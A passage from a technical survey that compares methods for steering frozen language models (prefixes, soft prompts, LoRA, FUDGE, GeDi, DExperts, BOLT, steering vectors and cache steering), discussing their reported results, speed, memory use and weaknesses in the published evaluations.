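| Plain prefix | 81.6% | 82.4% | 20.8 | 16.3% |
| Contrastive prefix | 89.5% | 86.7% | 37.7 | 17.3% |
| PriorControl | 97.1% | 95.9% | 54.3 | 29.1% |
| PriorControl, moved past the centre | 99.7% | 97.8% | 54.6 | 29.8% |

These percentages come from different classifiers than those of Ma and colleagues, so the two tables are not comparable. Within this test, the plain prefix was barely better than PPLM on sentiment. Its low perplexity is also less impressive than it looks, because its texts used only about half as many distinct words. *LiFi* (2024), a paper on a competing method, describes prefix methods as efficient but weak at control. That description fits plain prefixes but not PriorControl, which also needs an encoder and a flow.

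### Several attributes at once

The simplest way to combine two trained prefixes is to place one after the other. But each was trained without the other, and they now have to share each head's attention. If each prefix on its own would receive half of a head's attention, leaving half for the text, then together the two prefixes and the text receive a third each. Each prefix therefore has less influence than it had in training.

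Ma and colleagues instead run the model separately with the prefixes for each attribute and add up the resulting logits. They tested combinations of a topic, a sentiment and the absence of toxicity:

| Method | Topic | Sentiment | Non-toxic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive prefixes, placed in a row | 70.7% | 68.0% | 92.3% | 77.0% |
| Contrastive prefixes, trained for combinations | 76.9% | 74.4% | 92.7% | 81.3% |
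| Focused prefixes, logits added | 88.0% | 77.8% | 93.7% | 86.5% |
| Distributional Lens | 84.7% | 85.7% | 90.7% | 87.0% |

Distributional Lens searches for prefixes in the region where the attributes overlap. It had the best average by a small margin, but adding an attribute means retraining all its prefixes. With focused prefixes, a user trains only the prefix for the new attribute.

Adding logits counts the frozen model's own preferences once for each attribute, because each set of logits contains them. With three attributes, if one word is twice as likely as another and the attributes affect neither, the first becomes eight times as likely as the second. Bayes' rule would count the frozen model's preferences only once. The extra copies make the text more predictable, whatever the attributes are.

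PriorControl combines attributes by averaging the centres of their Gaussians and sampling a point near the average. Clive and colleagues avoid the mismatch between separately trained prefixes by training them together. A shared prefix represents the task, and a shorter, input-dependent prefix represents an attribute such as the category of a fact. The gain over a single prefix was small, at 0.2 BLEU points on WebNLG and 0.75 on DART.

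### Turning PPLM's signal into a stored module

A user without labelled examples can generate them with PPLM. Madotto and colleagues did this for dialogue, where PPLM was far too slow to use live. They used PPLM to generate replies with a chosen attribute to 1,100 conversation openings. For each attribute, they then trained adapters on the replies to 80 per cent of the openings and kept the rest for testing. The adapters add less than 1.5 per cent to the model's parameters. They are layers rather than context vectors, but the original weights stay frozen, and one could train a prefix on the same replies.

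The adapters did better than PPLM, the method they had learned from. An independent classifier found the wanted attribute in 70.0 per cent of their replies, compared with 49.5 per cent of PPLM's, and their perplexity was lower, at 41.6 compared with 45.9. Human judges also found that the adapters expressed the attribute more consistently, and saw no significant difference in how human the replies sounded. The adapters may have done better because training on many imperfect replies picks out what they share and averages out their individual faults.

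The replies were less varied, though. The share of distinct words fell from 24 to 17 per cent, and negative replies relied heavily on "horrible", "terrible" and "worst". Some of the gain may therefore come from a few words that classifiers recognise easily.

Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Plug and Play with Prompts*, train a soft prompt directly with a classifier's gradient, without a generated dataset. GPT-2 large continues an opening phrase, and a smaller GPT-2 scores the result. To keep the process differentiable, they replace each chosen token with a low-temperature softmax, which puts nearly all the weight on one token. They also add a fluency penalty, similar to PPLM's KL penalty, but only during training.

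Trained on 480 opening phrases, the best of the five variants produced the wanted sentiment in 92.7 per cent of texts, at a perplexity of 24.6. PPLM did so in 58.3 per cent, at a perplexity of 39.9. The other four variants reached at most 61.5 per cent, so the result depends heavily on the exact setup. The test also used only 64 openings.

### Prefixes for reasoning

Steering a model's style or topic draws on abilities it already has. In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) tested whether prefixes can also improve reasoning, which developers usually do by changing the weights. They used ordinary prefix-tuning on worked solutions, training prefixes for Qwen2.5-7B on general reasoning examples and for a LLaMA-2 model on mathematics. They compared these prefixes with full fine-tuning, LoRA, soft prompts and examples placed in the prompt.

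The prefix reached 41.9 per cent accuracy on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the best result of all the methods. Gupta and colleagues report that its accuracy was about 11 per cent higher than that of full fine-tuning and its answers were 34 per cent shorter. The test limited reasoning to 4,096 tokens, which may have hurt the fine-tuned model more because its answers were longer.

The advantage did not extend to every test. On the AIME mathematics competitions, the prefix stayed at the original model's level of about 13 per cent, while fine-tuning and LoRA fell to about 10. On GSM8K, the prefix beat LoRA and came close to full fine-tuning on a large dataset, but the claim that it surpasses full fine-tuning is based only on GPQA Diamond. The prefix needed 59 per cent less training data and 46 per cent fewer parameters than LoRA to reach 50 per cent on GSM8K. Soft prompts brought only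 modest gains.

A weakness of the comparison with LoRA is that Gupta and colleagues applied it only to the matrices that produce keys and values, although LoRA can also change the feed-forward networks. In toy experiments by Petrov and colleagues, a model learned a counting skill through a LoRA update to those networks but not through a prefix of the same size.

Gupta and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the prefix's success. For a given input, an attention layer's output must lie in the space spanned by its value vectors. A LoRA update of rank r to the value matrix can add at most r new directions to that space, or t if that is smaller, where t is the number of independent directions in the input. A prefix of m positions can add up to m, whatever the input. If t is 200 and there is room for all the new directions, a rank-16 update can add up to 16, a 64-position prefix up to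 64, and a rank-128 update up to 128.

At equal size, this advantage mostly disappears. In a layer of width d, a prefix of m positions and a rank-m update to the value matrix both have 2md parameters. The prefix can then add more directions than the update only if the input has fewer than m independent ones. We also can't tell from the number of directions whether training finds useful ones, or how well the output adapts to each token.

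### Soft prompts against LoRA with ten examples

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (September 2026) compares soft prompts with LoRA in more detail, although it concerns images and robots instead of written style. Its main test adapts Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, to find objects in 20 specialised image collections, each providing only ten labelled images. The soft prompt consists of one to three vectors placed between the image and the text, and LoRA updates the attention and feed-forward matrices.

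| Method | Trained parameters | All collections | Aerial images | Documents | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0 | 10.8 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Soft prompt | 7,168 on average | 14.2 | 9.0 | 14.6 | 13.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 174.6 million | 14.2 | 20.2 | 19.9 | 9.6 |

The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the predicted boxes match the real objects. The two methods tied overall but differed widely by type of image, with LoRA far ahead on aerial images and the soft prompt ahead on sports. At the other five ranks tested, LoRA scored between 12.1 and 13.7. It reached 14.8 when its prompts included written instructions for each type of object, but the study did not test soft prompts with such instructions.

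The study describes a soft prompt as a weaker "optimisation lever" than LoRA. The soft prompt is the only trainable part, and backpropagation has to pass through every frozen layer to reach it. LoRA has trainable matrices in each layer, the nearest of them one layer from the loss. A prefix resembles LoRA in this respect because it also has trainable vectors at every layer.

In practice, soft prompts were harder to train reliably. Across random seeds, the standard deviation of the scores averaged 28 per cent of the mean, and in the study, LoRA was more stable. The length of the soft prompt also mattered. On one collection, a soft prompt of eight vectors reduced the frozen model's score from 27.6 to 5.9.

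Neither method could supply knowledge the model lacked. On medical images, both scored below 1, while a specialised detector trained on the same ten images scored 35.3.

### Forgetting and reversibility

Training a model for one task can damage its other abilities. The same study tested the adapted models on general questions about images. LoRA lost 35 per cent of the original model's accuracy at rank 64, the setting that matched the soft prompt, and 56 per cent at rank 128. A rank-4 update tested on a different task, locating an object from a description, caused no measurable loss.

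The study reports zero forgetting for soft prompts because the program omits the soft prompt for unrelated tasks, leaving exactly the original model. But LoRA can be switched off too, as long as its update is stored separately from the original weights. The figures therefore compare an active LoRA update with an absent soft prompt. They show what happens if one adapted model has to handle every task, or if the program cannot identify the task.

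An active context vector can also override abilities that the model already has. In the study's robot experiments, a frozen control model learned from ten demonstrations per task:

| Task | Frozen model | Soft prompt | LoRA, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an object to a cabinet | 5.0% | 23.3% | 23.3% and 26.7% |
| Turning on a tap | 5.0% | 31.7% | 21.7% and 26.7% |
| Opening a drawer | 30.0% | 21.7% | 66.7% and 78.3% |

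The soft prompt did about as well as LoRA on the two tasks that the frozen model could barely do, but it made the model worse at opening drawers. Stopping training early raised success on that task to 45.0 per cent, still far below LoRA. Each figure is based on 60 trials, so small differences could be due to chance, but the gap on the drawer task is too large to be chance.

Full fine-tuning is the hardest to reverse because undoing it requires a saved copy of the original weights. A merged LoRA update can be subtracted from the weights, and a prefix or soft prompt can simply be left out.

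### Training and serving in practice

Training fewer parameters does not reduce computation in proportion. Li and Liang needed 0.2 hours per round for a prefix and 0.3 for full fine-tuning, because both require a forward and a backward pass through the whole model. The September 2026 study found that the frozen model's activations take up most of the memory, so training a few thousand numbers can need as much memory as training a LoRA update. The main saving is in storage, where an average soft prompt takes up about 30 kilobytes and the rank-64 LoRA update takes up 666 megabytes.

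When many users share a model, the program can process their requests in one batch and put a different prefix in front of each. Unmerged LoRA updates require separate matrix products inside the layers, and merging them prevents users from sharing the weights. For a single task, a merged LoRA update is more efficient to run than a prefix because it adds nothing to the cache. But a prefix is short compared with examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, Gupta and colleagues' prefix used 90 per cent less computation than the best set of examples and scored 44.8 points higher.

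Software support also differs. Soft prompts work in unmodified vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The September 2026 study added the learned vectors to the model's vocabulary as new tokens, which a request can include like ordinary words. Prefixes cannot be added this way because they do not correspond to any input token, and Gupta and colleagues note that current software has no built-in support for trained caches.

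A stored vector also depends on the model it was trained for. When the September 2026 study loaded its soft prompts into the newer Qwen3.5-9B without retraining, the average score rose only from 9.9 to 10.7. Scores rose on 13 of the 20 image collections and fell on the other seven.

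## Other ways to control a frozen model

Prefixes, soft prompts and edited caches all change the context that the frozen model conditions on. Other methods act after the model has computed its next-token probabilities, or change the wording of the prompt. Most of these alternatives need no gradients through the large model, and several have outperformed PPLM in direct tests.

### Reweighting the next-token distribution

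Weighted decoding multiplies each word's probability by a factor and then normalises. It did poorly on sentiment in PPLM's original evaluation, but the version tested there used a crude factor. Three later methods keep the same form,

p̃(w) ∝ p(w) f(w)

and compute a better f(w). Here p(w) is the frozen model's probability for the word w, given the text so far.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train a small classifier to read an unfinished text and predict whether the finished text will have the attribute. They cut each labelled training text off at every possible point and give all the fragments the label of the whole text. When generating, the program adds each of the 200 most probable next words to the text in turn, and f(w) is the classifier's prediction for the result. By Bayes' rule,

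p(w | text, a) ∝ p(w | text) p(a | text, w)

so a perfect classifier would make the program sample from exactly the right distribution. The earlier example with three binary digits, exactly one of which must be 1, illustrates this. If the first digit is 1, only one of the four possible endings is valid, so f = 1/4. If it is 0, two of the four are valid, so f = 1/2. Both digits start out equally likely, so the program now picks 1 with a probability of 1/3, which is correct. Merely ruling out impossible digits gave 1/2.

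PPLM's word list scores only the next word, while FUDGE can favour words that make a listed word more likely several steps later. Given a list of words about space, FUDGE generated text about a "mysterious ship" that would land on Earth, although "ship" was not on the list. In a comparison without reranking, human judges found 74 per cent of FUDGE's texts on topic, compared with 45 per cent of PPLM's. They rated fluency at 4.16 out of 5 for FUDGE and 4.05 for PPLM.

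The difference was larger for poetry. Given the first line of a Shakespeare couplet, the model had to write a second line with the right rhythm and rhyme that also ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded in 44 per cent of cases, a fine-tuned GPT-2 in 21 per cent and PPLM in none. Yang and Klein suspect that PPLM failed because its classifiers take the frozen model's last hidden layer as input, and information about rhythm and rhyme may be hard to extract from that layer. FUDGE's classifiers use the text itself, so PPLM's failure here is only weak evidence against gradient updates.

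### Using small language models as judges

A classifier that has to read every candidate word separately needs about 50,000 passes to cover GPT-2's vocabulary. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid this with a small language model trained to write text for a given label, such as "positive" or "negative". The program runs it twice per token, once with the wanted label c and once with the opposite label c̄. Each run gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. If the two labels are equally common, Bayes' rule turns these into

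P(c | text, w) = P(text, w | c) / [P(text, w | c) + P(text, w | c̄)]

Features common to both labels cancel out. Suppose the small model was trained on film reviews and gives "film" a probability of 0.10 under both labels, but gives "wonderful" 0.03 under the positive label and 0.01 under the negative one. If both labels are equally likely given the earlier words, the formula gives "film" a 0.5 chance of being positive and "wonderful" 0.75. The method therefore favours praise without steering every text towards films.

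Krause and colleagues raise this probability to a power before using it as f(w), and they also average the small model's log-probabilities over the length of the text. The averaging makes a large power necessary. At the twentieth word, it shrinks the threefold preference for "wonderful" to a factor of 3^(1/20), or about 1.06, and the chance of being positive falls from 0.75 to 0.514. With a power of 30, the setting in later comparisons, "wonderful" still gains a factor of about 2.3 over "film". (This leaves out a scale factor that the method learns.)

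Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, drop the classification step. They fine-tune one small model on text with the attribute, the expert, and another on text with the opposite attribute, the anti-expert. With z, z⁺ and z⁻ for the logits of the frozen model, the expert and the anti-expert, the steered distribution is

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

In the multiplicative form, f(w) = (p⁺(w)/p⁻(w))^α. At α = 2, "wonderful" from the example above gains a factor of nine over "film". The ratio can be huge for a word to which both small models assign a very low probability, so the program first discards all words outside the frozen model's shortlist of probable ones. Focused prefixes use a similar subtraction, but with two prefixes instead of two extra models.

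The expert and anti-expert can be much smaller than the model they steer, and they need little data. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning, DExperts reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi did.

### Toxicity, sentiment and speed

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence openings from the web for testing how often a model produces toxic text. Liu, Sap and colleagues took 10,000 nontoxic openings and used each method to generate 25 continuations per opening, each up to 20 tokens long. They ran PPLM on only 1,000 of the openings because it was so slow. An automatic scorer, Perspective API, rated the continuations.

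| Method, steering GPT-2 large | Openings with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, large experts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The percentages look high because an opening counts if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If every opening carried the same risk, 52 per cent would correspond to about 3 per cent of individual continuations being toxic, and 12.8 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

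PPLM had almost no effect here. It had worked well against adversarial triggers, but those may have been unusually easy to disrupt. The settings may also partly explain this result, because Liu, Sap and colleagues chose them by trying several on only 20 openings.

PPLM's sentiment results were weak as well. On openings that GPT-2 continued positively half the time, steering towards positive text raised the share of positive continuations to 52.7 per cent with PPLM, 86.0 with GeDi and 94.5 with DExperts. Steering towards negative text lowered it to 39.1, 8.7 and 3.8 per cent respectively. The comparison put PPLM at a disadvantage because the team reused the settings from the toxicity test. The step size of 0.20 was nearly seven times the value originally used for sentiment, and some of PPLM's texts had extremely high perplexity, a sign of collapse.

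Two of the papers also measured speed:

| Method | Seconds per token, GPT-2 XL (Krause and colleagues) | Seconds per 20-token text, GPT-2 large (Liu, Sap and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.060 | 0.094 |
| GeDi | 0.095 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, large experts | Not tested | 0.334 |
| PPLM | 3.116 | 25.39 |

In the first test, PPLM took 52 times as long as unsteered GPT-2, close to the earlier estimate of about 42 passes per token for classifier steering. In the second, PPLM took 270 times as long with the same number of updates, so much of that slowdown must come from the software or from how the program grouped its work. GeDi and DExperts took 1.6 to 3.6 times as long as unsteered generation.

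### Optimising a whole text at once

Reweighting works from left to right, so it cannot use a sentence that comes after the gap it has to fill. Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, remove this restriction by optimising all positions together. They represent a text of T tokens as a "soft" sequence ỹ, with one adjustable logit for each vocabulary word at each position. For 20 tokens, that is about a million numbers. An energy function adds up everything the text should satisfy:

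E(ỹ) = −Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(ỹ)

Each fᵢ scores one requirement, such as fluency or the presence of a keyword, and λᵢ is its weight. The program then lowers the energy using Langevin sampling, which takes noisy gradient steps.

For example, when the program fills the gap in "The … has eight legs", one requirement is that the frozen model should assign a high probability to "has eight legs" after the missing word. After 2,000 optimisation steps, the program turns the soft sequence into words. At each position, it picks the candidate with the highest optimised logit from the frozen model's most probable candidates.

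Qin and colleagues tested this on stories with a missing middle sentence. Crowdworkers rated the coherence of the completed stories at 2.96 out of 5, compared with 2.70 when GPT-2 was given only the beginning. The gain is modest given that the method took 33.6 seconds per sample with GPT-2 XL in another of their tests.

*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022) introduced MuCoLa, which applies the same kind of update to token embeddings instead of logits. In GPT-2 large, a 20-token text has 25,600 adjustable numbers under this method. Like COLD, MuCoLa only approximates its target distribution, as the earlier toy test showed.

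### Optimising biases while the model writes

Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *BOLT*, blame the slow progress of these samplers on their treatment of tokens. COLD and MuCoLa optimise the vectors directly and have to rediscover which words can follow each other. BOLT lets the frozen model write the text normally and adds an adjustable bias bₜ to its logits at each step t:

yₜ = zₜ + (1 − t/L) bₜ

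where L is the length of the text. The weight shrinks towards the end because early changes already influence everything after them. The program writes a complete text, always taking the top word, and computes the energy. It then updates all the biases by gradient descent and writes the text again.

Choosing the top word blocks the gradient, as sampling does. BOLT uses a straight-through estimator, which takes the chosen word in the forward pass but treats the choice as if it were smooth in the backward pass. The gradient is therefore only approximate, like the one from PPLM's mixed embedding.

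BOLT resembles the methods that optimise a vector for each query, but its vectors never enter the cache. It avoids the limits of a single fixed offset at the output because each position has its own bias.

| Method, steering sentiment | What it adjusts | Tokens per second | Intended sentiment, by separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | Logits at every position | 2.04 | 55.1% |
| MuCoLa | Embeddings at every position | 0.80 | 86.6% |
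| BOLT | Biases added to the model's logits | 13.79 | 80.1% |

Human judges chose BOLT's text as the most fluent 74.4 per cent of the time, MuCoLa's 10.0 per cent, and a third method's the rest. But they found the intended sentiment in 65.0 per cent of MuCoLa's texts and 56.7 per cent of BOLT's. BOLT had the lowest automatic toxicity scores on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, but human readers saw hardly any difference in toxicity. They marked 15.5 per cent of BOLT's texts as toxic, 16.0 per cent of MuCoLa's and 16.9 per cent of COLD's.

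BOLT loses its advantage in fluency when the requirements are strict. When a sentence had to include four or five given words, BOLT needed more updates and its perplexity rose to 34.6, compared with 18.6 for COLD. Lorandi and Belz later found that BOLT took 289 seconds per text with four keywords. At least one keyword appeared in 99 per cent of the texts, but all four appeared in only 27 per cent. A version of BART fine-tuned for this task included all four every time and took 0.05 seconds.

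### Average differences instead of gradients

Steering vectors avoid optimisation altogether. With h⁺ and h⁻ for the hidden states from prompts with and without the wanted behaviour, the usual vector is their average difference over N pairs:

s = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

During generation, the program adds c·s to the hidden state of each new token, where c sets the strength. This takes only one vector addition per token, but the effects accumulate because each addition changes the hidden states in the layers above and the keys and values that later tokens attend to, and the program adds the vector again at each of those tokens.

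In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) apply the same average to the cache instead. They compute one average difference for the keys and another for the values at each layer, and add them to the cached entries of the last prompt token. The model then writes without further intervention. Because it never processes those entries again, an edit at one layer cannot compound with the edit at the next before it reaches new tokens.

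The attention formulas from earlier show that adding c·S to a token's value shifts the head's output by aⱼ c S, where aⱼ is that token's attention weight. The shift has the same direction for every prompt, and only its size depends on the text. PPLM instead uses gradients to compute a new direction for each token of each text. Adding c·S to the key is less rigid than changing the value, because it changes the token's attention score by c q·S/√d, which depends on the query q.

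Belitsky and colleagues used cache steering to make small models reason step by step. In their positive prompts, the worked examples included reasoning written by GPT-4o, while the negative prompts gave only the answers. They tested six models with 0.36 to 8 billion weights on four sets of questions about science, arithmetic and common sense. Averaging the 24 results for each method gives:

| Method | Average accuracy | Arithmetic only (GSM8K) |
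|---|---|---|
| No steering | 57.7% | 49.1% |
| Steering vector at every token | 57.9% | 49.6% |
| One-time cache edit | 59.0% | 49.1% |
| Instruction to think step by step | 59.1% | 50.9% |
| Cache edit and instruction | 59.8% | 51.5% |

The cache edit beat the repeated steering vector, but a short instruction did as well as the cache edit. The cache edit also benefited from tuning its strength and other settings for each model and dataset. When the models sampled their answers instead of always choosing the most likely word, the edit did better than no steering in only 14 of the 24 cases, and in one of six on GSM8K. Cache steering may be more useful for changing the form of the reasoning, since it could also make a model argue by analogy or by cause and effect.

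### Plain instructions

PPLM needed gradients partly because GPT-2 could not reliably follow a request to write something positive. Models trained to follow instructions can do this from a prompt alone, which requires no training data, no second model and no access to the network's internals. The prompt occupies only a few positions in the cache.

As noted earlier, prompting also produced much more coherent text than steering vectors did. But the model may not follow an instruction, or may follow it only at first, and wording such as "slightly more formal" gives much coarser control than a number.

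### Twelve systems on the same test

In each comparison above, a team tested its own method. Lorandi and Belz instead ran twelve published systems under shared conditions. They used four sets of text openings and three random seeds, and scored each attribute with three classifiers. The main score is the average share of texts in which a classifier found the requested attribute.

| System | Sentiment | Topic | Seconds per text, sentiment | Memory |
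|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, a distribution of prefixes | 92.6% | 84.3% | 0.35 | 6.6 GB |
| DisCup, a prompt tuned with a classifier | 91.5% | Not tested | 0.50 | 5.0 GB |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% | 2.84 | 9.4 GB |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | 90.7% | 55.6% | 1.91 | 137.9 GB |
| Falcon 40B, instruction only | 79.8% | 45.9% | 1.37 | 83.6 GB |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% | 37.42 | 1.5 GB |
| BOLT | 63.6% | Not tested | 22.80 | 3.7 GB |
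| DExperts | 50.4% | Not tested | 0.19 | 9.2 GB |

Prior CTG is the PriorControl method from the discussion of learned prefixes. Its speed can be compared most directly with PPLM's, because both steered the same GPT-2 on the same type of graphics card and wrote up to 50 tokens. PPLM took 107 times as long. The other timings are harder to compare because DExperts and DisCup wrote at most 20 tokens, GeDi and the prompted models had a limit of 100, and the prompted models ran on faster cards.

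Prior CTG's lead over GeDi on sentiment depends on a single classifier. GeDi scores higher on two of the three, with 95.0 and 97.6 per cent compared with about 92.8 for Prior CTG. On the third, which came from the team that built Prior CTG, GeDi scores only 81.0 per cent. By majority vote of the three classifiers on each text, GeDi leads by 97.4 to 92.4 per cent.

The result for DExperts is almost certainly an error. The study's appendix gives the method's strength as α = 0, which removes the expert and anti-expert from the formula and leaves plain GPT-2. Half the requests were for positive text and half for negative, so a model whose output doesn't depend on the request should score about 50 per cent. DExperts scored 50.4 per cent, whereas the DExperts paper implies a score of 95.4 per cent on the largest of the four sets.

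A second system may have had a similar fault. Multi CTG, the Distributional Lens method that did well in an earlier comparison, got the sentiment right in 50.1 per cent of texts, the topic in 24.9 per cent and both in 12.5 per cent. With two sentiments and four topics, random guessing would give 50, 25 and 12.5 per cent. Lorandi and Belz treated each system's code as a black box, which makes such faults easy to miss.

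PPLM's figures need caution for other reasons. The program put the name of the requested attribute before each opening, and the study has no test of how much that label alone changed GPT-2's output. PPLM also had word lists for only one of the four topics, science and technology, which was the easiest for every system, so its 72.1 per cent on topics isn't comparable with the scores of systems that had to cover all four. The appendix also lists PPLM's word-list settings under sentiment and its classifier settings under topic, the reverse of the original method. These labels may simply be swapped, since sentiment took three times as long as topic, as expected with the correct settings.

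Lorandi and Belz conclude that published scores are a poor guide to performance under shared conditions. The new score was lower in five of the eight cases they could compare, and the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.31. The faulty DExperts run accounts for much of the low correlation, which rises to about 0.74 for the other seven pairs. PPLM scored 82.2 per cent on its own sentiment prompts, slightly above its published 78.8.

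The study also concludes that specialised systems consistently beat prompted general models. However, Llama 2 with a one-sentence instruction scored within two points of the best system on sentiment and 17 points above PPLM. It did much worse on topics. Both prompted models date from 2023, so the study does not show how current models would perform.

### What each method needs in practice

Access to the model often decides the choice before accuracy does:

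| Method | Access to the frozen model | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Text in and out | A sentence |
| FUDGE, GeDi, DExperts | Next-token probabilities | One or two small trained models |
| Steering vector, cache steering | Reading and changing activations | Contrasting prompts |
| Prefix | Gradients in training, then changing the cache | Example texts |
| PPLM, BOLT, COLD, MuCoLa | Gradients for every text | A differentiable score |

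A commercial model behind an interface usually offers only the first row, and sometimes part of the second. Liu, Sap and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 whose interface revealed the 100 most probable tokens at each step. The share of openings with a toxic continuation fell from 51.5 to 11.1 per cent, about the same result as with full access to GPT-2. But the small models must divide text into the same tokens as the large one, so a user cannot pair them with every model.

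Batching, or processing many users' texts in one pass, works best with methods that do the same work for each text. Adding a different steering vector to each text in a batch is simple. DExperts can share the large model's pass among all users, but each attribute needs its own expert and anti-expert. Gradient methods need a separate offset for every text and must keep every text's activations in memory for the backward pass. If the number of updates varies, as it does when a verifier stops the search, finished texts must also wait for the others or leave the batch.

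PPLM also interferes with cache sharing. When many requests begin with the same long instructions, a program can compute the instructions' keys and values once and reuse them. PPLM with a classifier edits the whole history differently for each text, so every request needs its own copy. For Llama-3-70B, at 0.33 megabytes per token, each copy of a 1,000-token prompt would take 330 megabytes. Cache steering changes the entries of one token, which take 0.33 megabytes, and all requests for the same behaviour can share the edited version.

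Most of these methods have a number that sets their strength. With DExperts, sentiment and fluency changed smoothly as α went from −3.4 to 3.4, so a user can choose any point between mild and strong. PPLM's useful range was much narrower. Basic FUDGE has no such setting. Multiplying the classifier's logits by a constant would add one, but Yang and Klein chose not to do this because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

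Combining attributes is simplest for methods that add a separate term for each one. FUDGE adds the log-probabilities from several classifiers to the frozen model's logits, as it did with rhythm, rhyme and sentence endings in the poetry test. This counts the frozen model's predictions only once, unlike methods that add several complete sets of logits. The sum is correct only if the attributes are independent given the text so far.

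Many papers score control of several attributes by averaging the results for each one, which often overstates how many texts have all of them. In the test by Lorandi and Belz, Prior CTG got the sentiment right in 85.5 per cent of texts and the topic in 64.9 per cent, an average of 75.2, but it got both right in only 53.9 per cent. PPLM got both right in 51.9 per cent, and Llama 2 with an instruction did so in 48.4 per cent.
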